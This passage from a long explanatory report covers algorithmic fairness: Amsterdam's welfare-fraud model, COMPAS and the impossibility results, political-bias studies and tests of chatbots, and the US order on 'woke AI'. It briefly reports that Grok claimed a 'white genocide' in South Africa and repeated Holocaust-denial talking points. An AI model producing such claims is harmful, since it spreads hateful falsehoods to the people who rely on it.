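The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Each recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", a judgement that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The investigations covered people whom somebody already suspected, so the model had few ordinary applications to learn from.

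### The welfare recipients' council

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised it on welfare. Members objected to variables such as year of birth because they thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. They also thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and said the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

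The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, says that citizen participation played a crucial role in the project. That overstates the council's influence, since it changed the list of features but could not stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal.

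Their distrust seems to be common among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Recipients were more sceptical of AI in benefit decisions than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

### The metric and the first model

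The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that unnecessary investigations do harm and that no group should suffer more than its share of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its impact on vulnerable groups.

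In May 2022, city analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Lighthouse Reports also published figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows.

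| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group whose applications were in order, because both figures have the same numerator. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, so the base rate, the share whose applications were not in order, is 47 per cent. The model flagged 34.58 per cent of all Dutch applicants. Subtracting the 13.70 per cent it flagged wrongly leaves 20.88 per cent flagged correctly, and 20.88/47 gives a true positive rate of 44 per cent.

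On the city's metric, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants: it wrongly flagged them 29 per cent more often than Dutch applicants. But a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants was wrong. An official who had chosen to measure that share, called the false discovery rate, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

The city's metric can also be equal for both groups when blameless people in one group are more likely to be investigated. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15 per cent of applicants in each group. Only 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had an application in order, so 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, of these blameless people would have faced an investigation, compared with 28 per cent of blameless Dutch applicants.

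The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which developers rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias on both characteristics, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The caseworkers' bias against Dutch applicants might have helped to produce the model's bias against non-Dutch applicants. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 60 applications from each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers catch all the errors, but they also investigate 68 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants whose applications have no serious errors. The archive then holds 128 Dutch cases, 47 per cent of them with errors, and 100 non-Dutch cases, 60 per cent of them with errors. A model trained on this archive will learn to associate the typical features of non-Dutch applicants with errors, even though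 errors were equally common in both groups. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam.

### COMPAS and the impossibility result

Much the same dispute had already arisen over COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups.

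ProPublica's and Northpointe's findings were both correct. ProPublica compared false positive rates and the rates of missed reoffenders, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were connected.

Let *p* be a group's base rate, D its false discovery rate, FPR its false positive rate and TPR its true positive rate. Wrong flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group, and correct flags make up TPR × p. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also D/(1 − D), so:

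FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [D / (1 − D)] × TPR

Amsterdam's figures satisfy the equation:

- Dutch: (0.4705 / 0.5295) × (0.3960 / 0.6040) × 0.4440 = 0.259
- Non-Dutch: (0.5971 / 0.4029) × (0.3333 / 0.6667) × 0.5922 = 0.439

This only checks the arithmetic, because the base rates and true positive rates come from the same published numbers. The equation becomes more informative with the base rate on its own side:

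p / (1 − p) = [FPR × (1 − D)] / [TPR × D]

If two groups have the same FPR, TPR and D, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. Two groups with different base rates therefore can't match on all three measures, unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct ones, because the formula then divides by zero.

In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been (0.51/0.49) / (0.39/0.61), or about 1.6, times the rate for White defendants. No adjustment to the score could have removed this gap while keeping the other two rates equal and above zero.

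Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set out three conditions:

- Among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent have the property.
- People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

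All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available information allows perfect prediction. A score that comes close to meeting all three must also come close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also covers human judgement, and Amsterdam would have faced the same conflict if it had kept its caseworkers.

The result takes the recorded base rates as given. COMPAS's developers could not observe crime itself, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in this setting as future arrest. Amsterdam's rates of 47 and 60 per cent depend on whom officials chose to investigate and what they counted as a problem. If the true rates were equal, the mathematical conflict would disappear, but nobody could tell this from the recorded labels.

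### How far the metrics conflict

Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This claim goes further than the theorem, which rules out perfect equality on all three measures but not improvement on several at once. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, a quarter of flags cancelled |
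|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Four of the gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same, so "always" is wrong. This would still be a bad policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and lets more faulty applications through. A more accurate model could also narrow several gaps, without giving up correct flags.

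Some metrics don't conflict at all. The false positive share is simply the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate:

wrongly flagged / group = (flagged / group) × (wrongly flagged / flagged)

If two groups have the same flag rate and the same false discovery rate, they must also have the same false positive share, whatever their base rates. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 30 faulty applications in one group and 50 in the other. If a model flags 20 people in each group and is wrong about 5 of those 20, all three measures are equal across the groups. Because the base rates differ, however, the model catches half of the faulty applications in the first group but only 30 per cent in the second, and its false positive rates are 7 and 10 per cent.

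In principle, Amsterdam could therefore have equalised both its chosen metric and the false discovery rate it had rejected, if it had accepted a model that caught a smaller share of the faulty applications in one group than in another. The equation doesn't determine whether that difference is acceptable, which is a question of welfare policy.

### Reweighting by nationality

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the first model. They reweighted the training data using the kind of method described in the background section. Cases that had deserved investigation now counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if not. For cases that had not deserved investigation, the team did the reverse.

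In tests, the correction achieved its main aim, as the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, with a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy in the city's internal testing. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, the city announced that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still contains that claim.

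Reweighting left men at the same disadvantage as before and substantially widened the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap for full-time parents, whom the original model wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, wrote that the corrected model might still treat migrant women unfairly, and that if the city fixed that, it might still treat migrant women in certain postcodes unfairly. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of Western men, 10 per cent of Western women, 10 per cent of non-Western men and 20 per cent of non-Western women. If the four groups are equally large, it wrongly flags 15 per cent of each nationality group and 15 per cent of each gender.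 A test of either characteristic alone will find no bias, although the model wrongly flags non-Western women twice as often as Western women.

Developers can test such combinations, and reweighting can treat each one as a separate group, but the groups soon become small. Splitting 3,400 cases by gender, nationality, parenthood and four age bands produces 32 groups averaging about 106 people, and the smallest would have far fewer.

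### The pilot

In the 2023 pilot, staff ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the city's research website from April to August, and the Algorithm Register from April to July. All three agree that the model was now scoring real applications and that a flag could lead to an investigation.

The corrected model was biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model recommended more of them and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases.

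On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance could partly agree if the city meant false positives as a share of flags. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and are wrong about 38 of them, or 54 per cent. A model that flags 100 and is wrong about 53, or 53 per cent, has a slightly lower error rate per flag but causes 15 more unnecessary investigations. The city's summary does not include the figures needed to check this explanation.

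It is also unclear whether anyone can compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the MIT Technology Review article, says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so a direct comparison was impossible. In the register's account, a staff member checked each flag before a full investigation began. That check may be why the two accounts differ, but someone who sees only the applications the model flagged can't provide an independent second opinion.

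In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He had set the condition that the city be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and it couldn't be. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

De Koning had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers. The city had itself measured the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals, and the existing process would probably have failed to meet the alderman's condition too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

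### Why the correction failed

The easiest fault to identify is the threshold. More than half of the training cases were positive, so the model learned to expect problems in about half of all applications. Its scores would be too high for a population in which problems are rare. If the model's scores were accurate on training data that were half positive, one can adjust them for a population with a lower base rate *p*:

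odds among applicants = odds from the score × p / (1 − p)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7 per cent of applicants deserved investigation, the adjusted odds would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. A threshold that seemed to mean "more likely than not" would therefore have selected many people whose chance of having a problem was that low. To require a true probability of 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These numbers are only illustrative, because 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many applications really had problems.

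Lighthouse Reports thinks a technical fix, raising the threshold, could easily have solved the problem of too many flags. It is less likely to have fixed the bias. Moving the threshold changes the false positive share in every group, but by different amounts if the groups' scores are spread differently. The gap might therefore have narrowed or widened. The published analysis doesn't include a test of the pilot data at other thresholds.

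The applicants had also changed. A model that treats groups equally in one population can treat them unequally in another, even if nobody alters the model. For example, a hypothetical model might flag everyone with more than three previous addresses. In the test data, 15 per cent of Dutch applicants and 15 per cent of non-Dutch applicants have moved that often and submitted a correct application, so the model wrongly flags the same share of each group. A year later, rising rents have forced more young Dutch people to keep moving, and the model wrongly flags 24 per cent of Dutch applicants and 15 per cent of the others.

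Reweighting is vulnerable to this problem because its weights come from the training data. Amsterdam's weights compensated for the difference between Western and non-Western people in an archive of past investigations. If that difference was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected, which might explain why the bias by nationality reversed. Overcorrection doesn't explain the reversal by gender, because nobody had reweighted by gender and men were still at a disadvantage in the tests after the correction. Something other than the weights must have changed between the tests and the pilot.

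Engineers can deal with a changing population by weighting training cases to resemble current applicants, recalculating the weights as new results come in, or running the model alongside caseworkers for several months before it affects anyone. All three methods need recent cases with reliable labels, including a random sample of people whom neither the model nor a caseworker found suspicious. Without that sample, the city could not know how many faulty applications it had missed in each group.

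Chance might account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or about 22 per cent more women. If the model's true error rates for men and women were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many errors, 160 and 195, the same relative gap or a larger one would occur only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The city could reasonably call its bias analysis inconclusive, but the same uncertainty applies to the good results it had relied on before the pilot.

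The labels are a more serious problem, because they affect the test as well as the training. A flag counts as a false positive if an investigator decides the application didn't deserve it. Suppose the model flags 100 men and 100 women, and half of the applications in each group have a real problem. If investigators dismiss 11 of the women's problems as trivial, they will record 61 false positives for women and 50 for men. The count is again 22 per cent higher for women, even though the model treated both groups identically.

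In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been. Both findings relied on investigators' judgements of which flags were wrong, so the investigators might have caused both patterns, as might real differences between the applicants. To separate these explanations, the city could have asked several investigators to judge the same files with names, nationality and gender removed, and measured how often they agreed.

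Amsterdam's experience fits what a researcher at the Dutch statistics office (CBS) had found while working on fair algorithms in consultation with the city. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer don't always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

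Finally, the city corrected for nationality but not for gender or parenthood, so nothing limited those gaps, and in tests before the pilot the gap for parents grew. Reweighting for gender and parenthood as well could have reduced the gaps in the training data, but it would have made the groups smaller and the weights less stable. It would also have been as vulnerable to a change in the applicants as the correction for nationality.

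The extra year de Koning wanted would have been enough time to correct the threshold and find out whether the reversal was due to chance, but the labels would have become more reliable only if the city had also changed how investigators judged the files.

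## Chatbots: correcting political and cultural bias without an agreed neutral point

In principle, a welfare application in Amsterdam either met the rules or didn't, even when investigators disagreed about it. A company trying to correct a chatbot's political bias has no such fact to check the answers against. People disagree about what an unbiased answer on abortion or border control would be, so the company has to choose a standard before it can measure bias.

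### Where a chatbot's makers choose values

Engineers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, they produce a base model by training a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the company teaches the base model to answer questions the way the company wants.

A company building a chatbot first decides which websites, books and languages to include in the training data and what to filter out. Outsiders can seldom check these decisions. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, third parties, users and trainers.

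Post-training usually includes human feedback, and the people who rate the answers follow the company's instructions. If those instructions favour answers that take a clear position, the chatbot will turn out differently than if they favour answers that set out several views.

Some companies also write down how the model should behave and train it to comply. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training its chatbot Claude since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should inform people, not push them to question their views. Many teachers would object to the second trait, because they think such questioning is part of education. Publishing the list lets critics see what they disagree with, though it doesn't make the list neutral.

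OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), these rules commit the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes how the Model Spec's "chain of command" limits that control. OpenAI's rules limit what other businesses can tell the model to do, and users can change only what OpenAI and those businesses allow.

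Finally, a company can give a finished model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before every conversation. Anthropic uses one to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms. Rewriting a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model, but the effect is less certain. Anthropic reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve.

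### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences in values between models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The study has since appeared in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

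Models often change their answers to direct questions about their opinions when the wording changes. The researchers therefore asked 19 models instead to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other politically relevant people, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1. They did this in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

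The team also gave each person tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. A single dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation between combinations of model and language.

| What varied | Some of the differences |
|---|---|
| Region | Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. |
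| Language | Models were more critical of the West in Russian, and relatively favourable to free-market advocates in Arabic. |
| Company, United States | Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values. xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. |
| Company, China | Baidu's model leaned towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's towards the United States and Europe, compared with each other. |

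A model's region and the language it answered in had a larger effect together than either had alone. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Company reputations were a less reliable guide. In this test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, while Meta's were closer to Gemini.

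Each model rated its own text, which is a weakness of the method. If a Chinese and an American model wrote the same paragraph about an activist but rated its tone differently, the study would record a difference in their attitudes to the activist. Using the same rater for every description would avoid this problem.

### Do the creators' views cause the slant?

The experiment didn't test whether engineers pass their own beliefs on to their models, although the paper's title could suggest that they do. A Chinese company may train on more Chinese text, hire Chinese raters and have to obey Chinese law. Any of these could produce the observed pattern even if the engineers privately disagreed with it. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

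They argue that the language of the training text can't be the whole explanation, because models from different regions also differ. But their term "design choices" covers both text selection and later training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training comes closer to identifying a cause. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven small models that anyone can download, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each prompt described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied the order of the names and which country was the aggressor. They measured preference as the log-odds of choosing China over the other country, so 0 means no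 preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, not significantly different from 0. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so its preference didn't come only from facts about China.

This is good evidence that post-training can create a national preference, or at least bring one out. The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. All three Western models became less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, but only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their own side, but if each were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5 per cent of the time.

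A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. The researchers could not tell whether a company had intended the change or caused it by accident while training the model to be helpful.

They also tried a simple correction, a system message telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Qwen's preference fell by 56 per cent when they asked which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36 per cent when they asked which had acted less justifiably.

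### How companies score political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias in late 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political positions each | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with opposing positions in each pair |
| What the test scores | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving personal opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equal help for both sides, plus separate scores for mentioning opposing views and for refusals |
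| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ideal | Objectivity as the Model Spec defines it | Equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing views |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models | Even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

Each company defined the ideal, wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader. Both had a commercial reason to score well. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

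To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 score a sample of the answers. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model graders are consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share a slant. The models also applied different standards of equal treatment. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

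The small differences at the top of Anthropic's table don't establish a ranking. The company tested Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledged that such prompts can noticeably change the results.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 per cent of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

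Newer models did much worse in a Washington Post test of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all the issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, but never only a right-leaning view.

These results wouldn't necessarily contradict the companies' tests even if the models had been the same. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when asked which side is right.

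### One question, three targets

Even a perfect grader would need a standard to grade against. Suppose people in a city ask a chatbot, "Has the rent cap made it easier to find a flat?" The governing party says yes and the opposition says no. Nine out of ten sound studies find that getting a flat has become harder, but 60 per cent of residents believe it has become easier.

A company might measure what share of the chatbot's argument supports "easier". The target would be 50 per cent to treat the parties equally, about 10 per cent to agree with the evidence, and 60 per cent to match public opinion. The table shows how many percentage points each answer would be from each target.

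| Share of the answer supporting "easier" | Gap from equal treatment | Gap from the evidence | Gap from public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 10 | 50 | 0 |

A correction could bring any one of these gaps to zero, but never two at once.

Equal treatment limits a company's power to influence millions of users, but a party could then get half the answer for any false claim. Following the evidence is more useful to someone looking for a flat, but somebody has to judge which studies are sound. Evidence also can't settle whether the city should keep the cap, because that depends partly on how much weight to give existing tenants and newcomers. Matching public opinion leaves the company less room to impose its own views, but the chatbot then repeats popular mistakes, and the company still has to decide which public to match.

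Anthropic combines two of these aims. It wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is a sensible division, but people will argue about whether a consensus exists, for example when one study in ten contradicts the rest.

Each target in the example is a possible definition of neutrality, and a company could measure how far its chatbot is from that target. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, therefore overstated the difficulty when he told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". The harder problem is that people who prefer different targets may have no shared reason to choose one.

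De Bie compares chatbots to newspapers, which democracies allow to take sides as long as the press is free. He prefers rules against AI monopolies to rules that enforce neutrality. That could work for people who can choose between several chatbots and know their slants. It offers less to someone applying for a public benefit, who can't choose which model the government uses.

### Gemini's pictures of historical people

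In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, much as OpenAI had tried to do with DALL-E 2, but Gemini also did this when users asked for historical groups whose members were all of one race or sex. The results included inaccurate pictures of Vikings and America's founding fathers.

A prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify race or sex, so varied pictures are a reasonable response. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence were all white men, so an accurate picture of the signing has to show them that way. A formula that rewards equal shares of each race and sex treats both prompts the same way, and will score the accurate picture of the signing as biased.

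Supporters and opponents of diversity in image generators can agree that this was an error. They may still disagree about prompts between these extremes, such as "a surgeon in 1950", where, as with nurses, the right proportions depend on what the picture is for.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump cited these pictures, without naming Google, in the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

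The order justifies these rules by saying that Americans will rely on AI to learn and find information, so hidden agendas could distort what they are told. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A public buyer can reasonably insist on accurate products.

The dispute is mainly about what counts as ideology. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and defines it to include discrimination by race or sex, which most researchers would also call bias. But the definition extends to manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and to concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a company adjusts an image generator to show more women as chief executives, the model will score as less biased on many fairness metrics, but the government could regard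 the adjustment itself as bias.

The two principles can also conflict. In the rent-cap example, truth-seeking favours the answer that follows the studies, but the governing party might call that answer partisan. The neutrality principle depends on developers' intentions, which a test of outputs can't establish, as Bladon and Bent found with Qwen.

The order does allow companies to be open about their value judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts. Buyl and colleagues also recommend transparency about design choices, but warn that governments could abuse a requirement of neutrality because the term is so poorly defined. The Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

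Trump's use of "woke" somewhat supports the worry about vague terms. 商傳媒 reports that he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. That dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not about political slant in Claude's answers.

### Putting the order into practice

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contract terms on both principles and gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It repeats the neutrality principle but omits the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Sellers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report problems. Agencies may also ask for the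 results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed the principles, but the June draft dropped the reference to efforts and required contractors to ensure it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standards were vague and that no language model can be perfectly accurate, because its answers are probabilistic. It asked the GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead.

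The GSA issued the clause around the end of September 2026. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles in October.

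Hickok supports the aim of unbiased government AI but considers the budget office's guidance too weak, because sellers evaluate their own models and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation argued that xAI's Grok already violated the order, because Grok had claimed there was a "white genocide" in South Africa and used Holocaust-denial talking points. As of March 2026, Grok was still widely used across the government.

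Agencies must add the new terms to an existing contract before they extend it. But xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so unless the contract changes sooner, Grok could remain in use under the old terms until about March 2027, nine months before the guidance is due to expire.

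## The argument that mathematical correction leaves out the social setting

Companies test chatbots for political bias by examining their answers, and most fairness metrics likewise measure a model's outputs. Many researchers object that this leaves out the people, rules and institutions around the model, which also affect whether a defendant or a job applicant is treated fairly. Together with the model, these form a sociotechnical system.

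*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critiques of technical fairness methods and sorts them into nine themes, such as who takes part in designing a system and what its long-term effects are. The survey covers only works presented as critiques, so it can't show how many researchers agree with them. That doesn't weaken the main objection, whose strength depends on its premises.

### Where to draw the boundary

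Programmers rely on abstraction, which means describing software only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads fairness researchers. Two of the paper's authors had helped develop one of the correction methods it discusses.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames, which differ in how much a researcher includes in the analysis. Its main example is the risk score that many American judges see when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial.

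| Frame | What researchers examine | A question about the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model | How well does it predict who will miss a court date? |
| Data | The model, its inputs and its labels | Does it wrongly flag one racial group more often than another? |
| Sociotechnical | The model and the people and institutions around it | Whom do judges release, and whom do they detain? |

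The algorithmic frame offers no way to define fairness. Most correction methods, including reweighting, belong to the data frame. But a court's output is a decision to release a defendant, set bail or detain them, not a risk score. A defendant who complains of unfairness is complaining about that decision.

### Five errors

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they leave out the social setting. One is the framing trap, which is to model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, but the judge who uses it would, on her own, detain 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. If she follows the tool in a random half of her cases and her own judgement in the rest, she will detain about 25 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B, a difference that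 testing the tool alone would not reveal.

| Who decides | Group A detained | Group B detained | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| The judge alone | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| The judge, following the tool half the time | 25% | 35% | 10 |

The developer can truthfully say that the tool's recommendations have no gap, but the defendants still face a gap of 10 points. That is half of what they would face without the tool, so the tool is useful even though its guarantee doesn't hold for their outcomes. People can also improve the result, as Allegheny County's screeners did when they overrode the child-welfare score.

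The portability trap is moving a method from one setting to another without checking that its assumptions still hold. Engineers value code that works anywhere, and the same algorithm can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Corrections also depend on assumptions. For example, reweighting can help if faulty labels caused the recorded difference between two groups, but it can do harm if the difference is real. Selbst and colleagues compare the trap to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.

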